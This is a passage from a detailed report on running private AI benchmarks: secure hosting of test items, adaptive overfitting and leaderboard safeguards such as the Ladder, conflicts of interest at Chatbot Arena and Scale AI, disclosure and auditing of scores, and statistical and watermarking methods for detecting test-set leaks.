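|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid API | The developer's systems, and its staff if a question is flagged | Price of the responses | The developer must follow its terms |
| Zero-retention API | The developer's systems during processing | Negotiation, and fewer available features | The developer must delete the text |
| Open model run locally | The evaluator | Hardware and technical staff | The evaluator must trust its own staff |
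| Closed model sent to the evaluator | The evaluator | Hardware and strong security | The developer must trust the evaluator with the model |
| Secure hardware | The evaluator and the approved program | Engineering and inspection | Both must trust the chip and the program |
| Encrypted computation | The evaluator | Very slow processing | Both must trust the method and its software |
| Evaluator inside the developer | The evaluator's staff, and possibly the developer's administrators | Salaries and lengthy negotiation | Each must trust the other's staff |

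Even the most secure arrangement must release a score, which reveals a little about the items. For most evaluators, a zero-retention API is the best protection available today when testing closed models. They can reduce the remaining risk by sending only part of the set and reserving the rest for models they can run offline, as the puzzle test ARC-AGI does with tiers of different secrecy. They will then have no score for closed models on the reserved part unless the developers agree to a more secure arrangement.

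## Publishing scores from a test nobody else can see

Each score gives a developer a little information about a test, even if every item stays secret. A developer that submits many versions of a model can use the scores to tune the model to the test. Readers who see only the published score cannot inspect the items and usually cannot find out how many versions the developer tried.

### Fitting a test through its scores

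Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, and each would solve 50% of all the items the test's writers could have written. An evaluator runs every version on 300 items. Chance spreads the scores around 50% with a standard error of 2.9 points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best version scores about 57%. If the developer announces only that score, it overstates the model's ability by about 7 points.

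Real versions of one model resemble each other, so the gain is smaller. If any two versions disagree on 10% of the items, their scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the best of 100 versions scores about 3 points too high. That could still change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

A developer can gain more by letting each score guide the next submission. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with 20,000 generated records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They held out half of the records. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated by chance with the labels in both halves, and combined 500 of them into one predictor. A predictor should score about 50% on random labels, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out half because the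 analyst had already used that half to choose the attributes.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. It compares each result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst's overfitted queries stay within the budget. The proven bound is too conservative for a commissioned set, because with its constants, answering 100 queries to within 10 points at 95% confidence would take more than a million items. In the experiment, much looser settings still prevented overfitting.

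In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 5 points and a developer's first version scores 50%. If the second scores 53%, the leaderboard still shows 50%, and the developer cannot tell whether the second version was slightly better or much worse. If the third scores 56%, the leaderboard shows 55%, because the method also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

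Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least half, and gives each question the answer that most of them gave. On a 300-item test, 100 random submissions would be enough for a score of about 63%. In their own trial, with 4,000 questions, an ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's ability. The Ladder's error was no larger than the amount by which the best random submission beat 50% by chance.

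The table compares how the worst-case error grows with the number of submissions (k) and the number of items (n). The values leave out constant factors, so they can be used to compare growth but not to predict the error in percentage points.

| | Worst-case error grows as | Value for 300 items and 100 submissions | Effect of 100 times as many submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leaderboard | √(k/n) | 0.58 | Multiplied by 10 |
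| Ladder | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 0.25 | Multiplied by 1.3 |
| Limit for any method | √(log k / n) | 0.12 | Multiplied by 1.4 |

The last row means that no scoring rule can remove luck from the best submission's score. With 100 equally good versions and a 5-point margin, the Ladder would probably still show 55% at some point. It stops a developer from building on many small differences, but not from choosing a lucky version. Rounding alone is weaker protection, because the attack works in theory even if the leaderboard rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is 5.8 points for 300 items.

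The attack requires control over individual answers and a good chance of guessing right, so it threatens multiple-choice sets much more than sets like FrontierMath, where a random number is almost always wrong. The main risk for sets like FrontierMath is using scores to choose between versions, and even this may do little harm on a large test. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition with 3,600 public test cases, the ranking hardly changed, because participants had barely overfitted.

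An evaluator that uses the Ladder should keep one record per developer, not one per account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, so a developer that submits through ten subsidiaries or contractors would require a test set ten times as large.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

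The best evidence that developers choose between versions in this way comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It is a public website where people enter a prompt, compare responses from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into a score for each model. Arena doesn't use commissioned items, but developers can test unreleased models on it under false names and see the results privately.

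*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points.

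Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they ran a live trial with its models. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

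Arena's objection to the simulation is stronger. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' case, points out that the 50-point gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. It also distinguishes picking a version that people really prefer, which is a legitimate use of a test, from picking one that was merely lucky. The researchers' simulation combines the two. In Arena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes each, and Arena expects that gain to disappear as new users vote. That is much less than 50 points, but four models fell within the 17 points between Cohere's identical copies, so luck could still move a model up a place or two.

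Arena receives new prompts every day, but the 300 items in a secret set stay the same, so the argument about new votes does not apply to a commissioned set. Running the winning version again averages out the variation in its answers, but the version keeps any advantage it had from suiting those particular items. The evaluator needs a reserve set of items that played no part in choosing the version. In the earlier example, the version that scored 57% would be expected to score 50% on the reserve set, and the evaluator should publish the reserve score.

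Even if people really do prefer the version a developer chooses, its score can mislead readers if the developer then releases a different one. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that the Llama 4 model Meta listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Developers can learn from the prompts as well as the scores, and Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% when it had one version on the site to 19.4% when it had three.

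Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena did neither. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still allows several private versions and sends the results only to the developer. It marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. A developer that gives Arena's users early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release that same model.

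### The case against private test companies

A secret test also requires readers to trust the evaluator, who may have reasons to favour some developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) focuses mainly on the risk from companies that sell training data and also rank models. Such a company has a financial reason to write items that suit its customers. It can also favour them by accident, because the tasks it sells for training may resemble those in its tests, and the same people may write the training examples and judge the models.

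The researchers tested the effect of shared judges by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the staff of two rival data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies on 805 new prompts.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
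|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The judges disagreed by about 12 points, and each favoured the copy trained on its own answers. On the rating scale that Arena then used, the models were 7 points apart according to GPT-4o and 81 points apart according to Claude. Without a neutral judge, the experiment can't show which judge was more biased. Language models are also known to favour their own writing, so the effect might be smaller with human judges. The effect should hardly matter for items with a single numerical answer that a program marks, although a company could still choose subjects that suit its customers.

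Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate the staff who sell data from those who test models, as banks separate departments with conflicting interests. That separation is hard for outsiders to check, but they can more easily check a list of customers and compare it with the rankings.

### Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards

Bansal and Maini's main example is Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. They reproduce a page from its website that lists OpenAI and Cohere as customers. In May 2024, Scale AI also began ranking models on its SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab.

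According to Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale paid for the tests itself, and experts wrote the prompts from scratch. The first four leaderboards covered coding, following instructions, mathematics and multilingual ability, and the mathematics test was based on GSM1k. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* adds that each had roughly 1,000 private examples, and that human judges compared the models' responses in pairs in every area except mathematics.

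Scale AI publishes its methods and general findings but keeps the prompts secret. It also publishes 95% confidence intervals, whereas Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In one version of the mathematics leaderboard, Scale listed a top score of 96.6%, give or take 1.0, and a fifth-place score of 94.9%, give or take 1.2. These intervals overlap, so the order of the top five was weak evidence of which model was better.

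SEAL's most unusual feature is its rule on repeat testing. By default, a model can appear only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts before. This protects against developers that keep prompts from their API logs, and stops them from choosing between versions by their scores. But Scale must then write new prompts for each developer's next model, and scores on different prompts are not directly comparable. Scale makes an exception for "major launches" where it considers the risk low, and shows those models in grey with a warning. This weakens the rule when developers have the most to gain from a high score.

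Scale AI still displayed the first-time rule in 2026, although its leaderboards by then combined private and public material. It does not seem to have applied the rule everywhere. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a test of software repair with 731 public tasks, 276 private ones from the unpublished code of start-up companies, and 858 that Scale holds back for its own analysis. When the software company Morph copied the private leaderboard in September 2026, the leaderboard included three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Scale may have treated the later models as exceptions or arranged for OpenAI to delete the code, but readers of the scores need to know which.

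Readers also have to take a lot about the private tasks on trust. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones. Scale Labs presents the private score as a more realistic measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar code, but the private tasks may just be harder, and outsiders cannot compare the two sets. OpenAI inspected the public tasks after the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It judged about 30% of them broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test in July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). Nobody outside Scale can check whether the private tasks have the same problem.

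Scale's conflict of interest has grown since Bansal and Maini wrote about it. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. By September 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both the public and private leaderboards. These rankings are not evidence of favouritism. Automatic tests mark the tasks, and Bansal and Maini saw no sign of bias in the SEAL rankings when they wrote. But the leaderboard page does not mention Meta's stake, and readers who learn of it elsewhere cannot check the private result.

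The risk is greater when people do the judging. Scale AI's later leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, ranks models by the preferences of contributors on Outlier, the platform Scale AI also uses to recruit people to produce training data. Bansal and Maini simulated this overlap.

### Private items and a public design

Truong and colleagues argue that evaluators can keep a test's content secret, including its questions, answers and marking rules, and still earn trust by publishing its design. The design is the definition of what the test measures and the evidence that its scores measure it.

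The SAT is one model for publishing scores from a private test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outside specialists review how individual questions perform and whether the test treats different groups fairly. A university can therefore judge whether the score is useful without reading the questions.

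For the clinical reasoning test in the earlier examples, the hospital could publish its definition of clinical reasoning, the share of items from each medical specialty, the instructions to authors, and a study comparing models' scores with doctors' ratings of the models' work on real cases. The study would be the most valuable of these and the hardest to do. The College Board can follow huge numbers of students through university, but an AI evaluator may have scores for only twenty models, too few to establish more than a rough relationship between scores and ratings.

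Truong and colleagues count the marking rule and the formula that combines item scores as content to be kept private, because a developer that does not know how much weight each ability carries has to improve all of them. But a secret formula also lets an evaluator change the weights after seeing the results. When a test consists of short answers that all count equally, a developer can exploit little in the formula, so the evaluator loses almost nothing by publishing it.

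Some researchers want everything public, because any hidden part may conceal bias, and would deal with leaks by constantly adding new items. Others would keep even the design secret, because developers can train for a published specification. The earlier evidence on templates lends some support to the second view, but a broad specification, such as "one item in ten concerns kidney disease", reveals much less than a sample item does.

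### What a report should disclose

A published design describes the test, but readers also need to know how the evaluator obtained each score. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short record to every score, because a model may find answers in one run and not in another. The record covers the kinds of items tested, the effort allowed (limits such as time, tokens and attempts), the controls on contamination, and whether the items can be regenerated. Evaluators can enter "unknown", which is more useful than leaving the information out. In their audit, only 13% of the documents reported the effort allowed.

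Failing to report the settings used in a test can matter more than contamination. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first results on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 41.8% in a later entry labelled "High". Scale's leaderboard mixes runs with different software and different limits on cost and steps, so these settings may explain some of the gaps between models.

A fuller report on the hospital's 300 items, which Company X paid for, might contain the following.

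| Subject | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Funder | Company X paid the full cost and helped to choose the subjects. It is also a customer of our data service. |
| Access | Company X has the questions and answers for 200 items and has received nothing from the other 100. |
| Model and settings | We tested the public version of 3 March, once per item, without web search, with up to 50,000 tokens per answer. |
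| Earlier runs | Company X reports running 12 earlier versions on its 200 items. We ran none on the other 100. |
| Scores and 95% intervals | 61% on the 200 items (54 to 68%) and 58% on the other 100 (48 to 68%). |
| Errors | Two doctors solved 50 randomly chosen items again and found 4 faulty. The true rate is probably between 3 and 19%. |
| Sample items | We have published six items, chosen at random, and removed them from the test before scoring. |
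| Unknown | We do not know whether Company X's contractors have seen its 200 items. |

The number of earlier runs lets readers estimate how much luck may have raised the score. If Company X chose the best of 13 unrelated versions on 200 items, it could expect to gain almost 6 points by luck. The evaluator can count its own runs but has to rely on the developer to report any others. It should also promise, before it knows the score, to publish every result, because otherwise a developer can pay for a test and suppress a bad result.

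Naming the funder and stating its access to the questions matters because readers judge a score differently if the developer owns the questions, as many did when they learned of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. Sample items help readers judge a test's style and difficulty, but only if the evaluator picks them at random, because choosing the most impressive items makes the set look better than it is. The template problem is a reason to publish only a few samples.

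### How an outsider can audit a secret set

An auditor can check most of these statements without publishing any items. Before the first test, the evaluator uses a standard program to convert the file of items, plus a long random string, into a short code called a hash, and publishes the hash. Nobody can recover the items from the hash, but changing a single character in the file would produce a different one. The auditor later repeats the calculation to confirm that the evaluator has not changed any items since. If the evaluator corrects an item, it publishes a new hash and the reason for the change.

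The auditor then chooses a random sample and has independent experts solve it blind, on offline computers at the evaluator's premises. If they find no faults in 60 items, the true error rate is probably below 5%. Even a small sample would expose a very bad set. At FrontierMath's 42% error rate, experts who recognise every fault would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding none in a sample of ten. At three hours per item and $100 an hour, checking 60 items would cost $18,000, about 2% of the earlier budget for a 300-item set.

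The auditor can also mark the models' stored responses again, recalculate the scores, and use API bills, which list the tokens used each day, to look for runs the evaluator did not report. If the bills show five full runs and the evaluator has published two, the evaluator has to explain the other three. Versions that a developer tested on its own computers won't appear in the bills, so the auditor would need the developer's records for those. Contracts and payments show who funded the work and whether the evaluator sells anything else to the developers it ranks.

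The published audit can give the sample size, the number and type of faults, the recalculated scores and any undisclosed payments without quoting any test items. Unlike NIST, most evaluators are companies or charities that depend on outside money. If the evaluator chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Instead, a group of developers and users could pay into a common fund and let someone outside the group choose the auditor.

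## Testing whether the set has leaked

The best way to find a leak is to compare a model's score on items that may have leaked with its score on items that almost certainly have not. Other tests check the model for traces of the items, but most require information that developers of closed models do not provide.

### Comparing a used part with a reserve

Before testing any model, the evaluator divides the set at random into two parts. It runs models on the used part and keeps the other part, the reserve, away from every model. To check a model for a leak, it runs that model on both parts with the same settings and calculates the gap between the scores and the standard error of the gap:

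D = p_U − p_R

SE = √(p_U(1 − p_U)/n_U + p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R)

Here p_U and p_R are the shares of the n_U used items and n_R reserve items that the model solves. If nothing has leaked, D should lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero about 95% of the time. Suppose a hospital has 200 used items and 100 in reserve. For a model that solves about half of them, the standard error is 6.1 points, so the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a leak that adds 17 points to the used score.

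The division has to be random because authors may run out of easy ideas, which would make the last 100 items harder than the first 200. Haimes and colleagues recommend a random reserve, as does *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaks from a model's internal activity. The paper also recommends publishing statistics on how well the two parts match, so that others can check them.

A reserve is no longer unseen once it has been used on a closed model, because the developer receives the questions. The hospital could divide its reserve into two batches of 50 and use one for each check, but the smallest leak it could reliably detect would then rise from 17 to 22 points.

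Some leaks raise scores on both parts of the set, leaving no gap between them. A breach at a data supplier may expose the whole set, in which case the evaluator needs a newly written twin set such as GSM1k. Items that share a template cause a similar problem. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, leaking one half raised scores on both halves about equally, so comparing them would have shown almost no gap. An evaluator can reduce this problem by putting all of an author's items in the same part, although the two parts may then differ more in difficulty.

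### Separating a leak from a difference in difficulty

Even a random division can leave one part harder than the other, so a gap in scores between the parts may not be due to a leak. A gap that stays the same across successive models, including those that predate the set, suggests unequal difficulty. A gap that opens suddenly with one model suggests a leak, because a leak affects only models trained after it happened.

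A gap in percentage points between the two parts can mislead, because it is zero both for a model that solves nothing and for one that solves everything. Comparing odds, the number of problems solved divided by the number not solved, is better. If the two parts differ only in difficulty, the ratio of their odds should stay roughly constant as models improve.

Models from developers that never had access to the used part provide a second control. If Company X's model scores 12 points higher on the used part than on the reserve, and three competitors' models average 8 points higher, the difference in difficulty probably explains 8 of the 12 points and a leak at most about 4. The evaluator can also run downloaded models on both parts offline to measure that difference without using up the reserve.

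### The FrontierMath comparison

FrontierMath allows a similar comparison because OpenAI has the solutions to only part of the set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the version of the benchmark from before the 2026 corrections.

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |
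| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 points |

In Tiers 1 to 3, the gap has the direction that a leak would produce. Its standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) = 0.075

or 7.5 points, so the gap is about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, nearly one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to +25 points, which includes both no leak and a very large one.

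In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had not received, the opposite of what a leak would produce. The same formula gives a standard error of 13.8 points, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance 3% of the time. This is significant at the usual 5% level, but Epoch AI reports that neither gap is statistically significant.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, supports Epoch AI. The model solved 18 of the 48 problems, 7 in the seen part and 11 in the unseen part. If the 18 solved problems were scattered at random among the 48, 7 or fewer would fall in the seen part 3.5% of the time. Results at least as unlikely in the other direction add 3.3%, for a total of 6.8%.

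The two methods disagree because the model can solve only a whole number of problems. Moving one solved problem from one part to the other changes the gap by 8.6 points, so only a few gaps are possible. The simple formula replaces these separate values with a smooth curve, which leaves out about half the probability of the observed result. With only 20 problems in one part, the exact test is the better choice.

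GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, showed a similar pattern. It solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, and Epoch AI reported that five were among the 20 problems Epoch had withheld.

| Model | Seen part, 28 problems | Unseen part, 20 problems | Gap | Odds on the seen part divided by odds on the unseen part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 solved | 5 solved | −14 points | 0.36 |
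| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 solved | 11 solved | −30 points | 0.27 |

The gap doubled in percentage points, but the odds ratio hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the 20 withheld problems are easier. But each ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and easier withheld problems could also hide a leak. If the seen problems are hard enough to produce a gap of −40 points without a leak, a leak that added 10 points to the score on them would produce the observed gap of −30. Epoch AI has tested other developers' models on the same 48 problems, and those models' gaps would help settle the matter.

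These figures could have missed a large leak. To have an 80% chance of being detected in Tiers 1 to 3, a leak would have had to add about 21 percentage points to the score, or 50 of the 237 problems. A leak that added 25 correct answers would have gone undetected about seven times in ten. In Tier 4, a leak would have had to add about 39 percentage points, or 11 of the 28 problems, to have the same 80% chance of being detected.

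Neither withheld part is a true reserve, either. OpenAI has the questions for all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so the comparison there can only show an advantage from having the solutions. Epoch AI must also send the withheld Tier 4 questions to OpenAI's computers whenever it tests an OpenAI model. The comparison also cannot detect help from published work, which could affect the withheld and shared parts equally. On one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

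### Contaminating a model on purpose

A test that finds no leak is more convincing if it can also detect a leak that the evaluator created deliberately. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran this check on a medical benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, later revised). Models read a doctor's request for specialist advice and recommend what to do, and are scored on how well their recommendations match those of a panel of specialists. The benchmark has 100 cases, each with ten variants that change details but not the right advice. In June 2026 the researchers published 30% of the material and kept 70% private.

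Wu and colleagues then built two systems designed to exploit the public cases. For one, they put those cases and the specialists' recommendations into Gemini 3.5 Flash's instructions. For the other, they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on 330 public examples for four passes. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones. None of the ordinary models they tested showed this pattern, and scores on the public and private cases had a correlation of 0.95.

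The experiment shows that the comparison catches a model that has just memorised the answers. It does not show that the comparison would catch a few stray copies in a large training set. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such copies hardly changed the number of problems a model solved. The clean result for ordinary models is unsurprising, since the researchers ran most of their tests in May and June 2026, and models already in use by then could not have trained on cases published in mid-June. The result is mainly useful as a baseline for later models.

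The high correlation adds little evidence, because a leak that raised every model's public score by ten points would leave it unchanged. *GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several mental skills, reports a more informative comparison, estimating the ability of 47 model configurations separately from public and private items. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was about 0.97, and the two estimates for a configuration usually differed by less than their margin of error. Even this comparison could miss a leak that helped all the models if the researchers judged the items' difficulty from the same models' answers, because the leaked items would just look easy.

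An evaluator with a secret set can repeat the NOHARM experiment offline by training an open model on the part of the set already used. Training separate copies for one, four and ten passes through the items would show how many times a model must see the items before the comparison detects a leak.

### Looking for traces in the model

If an evaluator has no reserve, it can examine the model itself, with one of three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the text the model writes. With grey-box access, it also sees the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and with white-box access it can inspect the model's internal numbers. Commercial APIs generally give black-box access.

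| Test | Access needed | What the developer receives | Use on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a partial item | Black-box | Part of each item | Possible, but finds only strong memorisation |
| False answers in the key | Black-box | The questions | Possible, if the answers leaked |
| Original order of items | Grey-box | The whole set | Rarely possible |
| Membership inference | Grey-box or white-box | Whole items | Rarely possible |
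| Watermark based on private rewordings | Grey-box | Several versions of each item | Rarely possible |
| Watermark based on word pairs | Black-box | Nothing from the set | Possible, but unproven on large models |

For the tests that closed models rule out, an evaluator working inside the developer's offices might obtain the necessary access.

The simplest test is to give the model the first half of an item and ask for the rest. Suppose one of the hospital's questions begins with a 43-year-old beekeeper who has a swollen knee. If the model continues with the sodium level, the recent trip and the two drugs that the author invented, it has almost certainly seen the question. Commissioned items suit this test because nobody could guess these invented details. A failure to complete the item means very little, since a model can benefit from a text it cannot recite. Oren, Meister and colleagues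 (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that methods of this kind require strong memorisation and do not guarantee a known rate of false alarms.

An evaluator can also plant false answers in the key. Angulo and colleagues recommend putting markers there to reveal a model that finds the key during a test, and the same method can reveal leaks into training. The evaluator writes a few extra items, stores an arbitrary large number as the answer to each, and leaves them out of the score. A model that worked out its own answer would practically never produce that number. Genuine mistakes in a key can also reveal a leak, but less reliably, because a model may make the same mistake as the author. For instance, Epoch AI could check whether OpenAI's models matched FrontierMath's wrong stored answers more often than other developers' models did.

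### The order of the items

Oren and colleagues devised a test for a leak of a whole file. If the items are in random order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order to any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and will then assign a higher probability to the original sequence. The evaluator divides the file into blocks of neighbouring items and calculates, for each block i,

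s_i = log p(original order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

It then tests whether the average of these differences is above zero by more than chance would explain.

To see how well the test works, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten known test sets, most with about 1,000 items. They found no sign of the three sets that appeared once, but every set that appeared ten or more times gave a p-value below one in a billion. In a second experiment with fewer copies, detection became reliable at around four. They also applied the test to five public models and eight benchmarks and found little evidence of leaks. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on one science benchmark, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline after so many comparisons.

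To prepare for this test, an evaluator only has to shuffle the set once and record the order. But the test is better at detecting a stolen file than a leak through an API, where each question arrives as a separate request and a model trained on the logs would probably not learn the sequence. It also misses rewritten items and reshuffled files. Running the test over an API would give the developer the complete set in order.

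### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods start from the loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. But loss is also low on text that is easy to predict, so researchers have developed many corrections. They usually measure a method's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

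Many early results were misleadingly good because the seen texts were older than the unseen ones, so a method could succeed by detecting the difference in period. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed such clues by matching the two groups in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. A classifier given only the texts, and not the model, then did no better than chance. Of the 18 methods tested on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, the best had an average AUC of only 0.68. One of the best was also among the simplest. It corrects the model's loss on a text for how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink that text.

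Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material, which is encouraging for sets like FrontierMath. Results also improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but improved little more at 32 billion. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42, so a comparison with carelessly chosen texts can be misleading.

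White-box access helps, though it is unclear how much. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan et al., 2026) describes a competition to identify which code files two models had trained on. The winning method, SERSEM, combined token probabilities with the model's internal activity and gave more weight to comments, long names and other signs of a human author. Its AUC was 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on the other, which entrants could not use during development. The other methods used only probabilities and scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

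The winning scores may be too high because of how the organisers chose the files. To remove obvious clues, they trained a classifier on the words in the files and kept only the files it misclassified. But reversing the classifier's predictions would sort all the remaining files correctly, so a method that learned from labelled examples could have exploited the same pattern. Katzy and colleagues also note that a method that is nearly certain about the files it flags will miss most of the others.

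Even the best method is therefore too unreliable to show that a model trained on one particular item. An evaluator can get a clearer answer by averaging the scores of many items in the used part and comparing that average with the reserve's. If the scores in each part follow a normal curve with the same spread, an evaluator whose method has an AUC of 0.68 needs about 36 items in each part for an 80% chance of detecting a leak. A weaker signal requires many more items. *Excess Separability* cites a white-box method with an AUC of 0.54 for texts that appeared once in training and 0.519 for texts that appeared twice. At 0.54, the evaluator would need about 780 items in each part, and at 0.519 about 3,450.

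Such methods have been disappointing in realistic tests. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models, and the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). In the first experiment, always answering "no leak" would have been right in half the cases.

The most successful method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares suspect items with items the model definitely did not train on. When the two groups were split at random from the same set, it raised no false alarms and found most of the leaks. It failed on the training and test portions of published benchmarks, because these differed in other ways. For example, it wrongly flagged OLMo 2 as having trained on two benchmarks. A commissioner can avoid this problem by holding back a random part of the set. The size of the set is still an obstacle, since the method missed many real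 leaks in Polish language models even with more than 1,000 items in each group.

The second method replaces the unseen items with machine-written imitations, but 2,000 texts were too few to produce convincing ones. The third, CoDeC, puts one item from the set in front of another and measures whether this makes the second easier for the model to predict. A model already trained on the set should gain little from the example. CoDeC gave similar scores to seen and unseen items from the same source, so it may detect familiarity with a type of item rather than a leak. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace openness about training data.

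### Watermarked items

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the evaluator adds to the items so that a model trained on them will show traces of it. Unlike a canary string, it is part of the wording, so it can survive when somebody copies the question without the rest of the file.

Evaluators can write several versions of each item, use one and keep the others private. A model that trained on the used version should predict it better than the private ones. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that this method detected leaks of two benchmarks with near certainty, while a rival watermark missed both when its pattern was only moderately strong. But *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) found that the STAMP method detected only some of the leaks in its tests and could raise false alarms more often than its stated rate.

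Their own method needs only the text that a model writes. They choose 250 pairs of common words at random, such as "below" and "prevent", and keep the list secret. A language model then edits the items so that these pairs appear together more often. To check a suspect model, the researchers ask it thousands of times to write a question and count how often the secret pairs occur together compared with other pairs. Because they chose the pairs at random, they can calculate exactly how often a model that had never seen the items would produce such a result.

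In experiments with four open models and three benchmarks, this method detected 58 of 60 leaks, compared with 36 and 10 for two other black-box watermarks. Each check used 20,000 responses, although 5,000 were enough for the one model on which the researchers varied the number. The method is especially useful for a secret set because the evaluator sends the developer nothing from the set during the check.

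Watermarking has not yet been tested on a realistic leak of a small set. Huang and colleagues watermarked 1,000 items at a time and used them in fine-tuning, a late stage of training that uses relatively little text. When the items made up 3.3% of that text, the watermark was still detectable in all four models, but at 0.7% only in the two larger ones. A set of 300 items containing 60,000 tokens would make up 0.000006% of a trillion tokens of general training text. Thoroughly rewriting the items can also remove the watermark.

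Editing an item can change its answer. On one benchmark, a language model that compared the original and edited versions judged that about 4% of answers had changed, so experts would have to check every item again. The researchers made their edits with GPT-5 over an API, so an evaluator would need to use an open model offline to keep a set secret.

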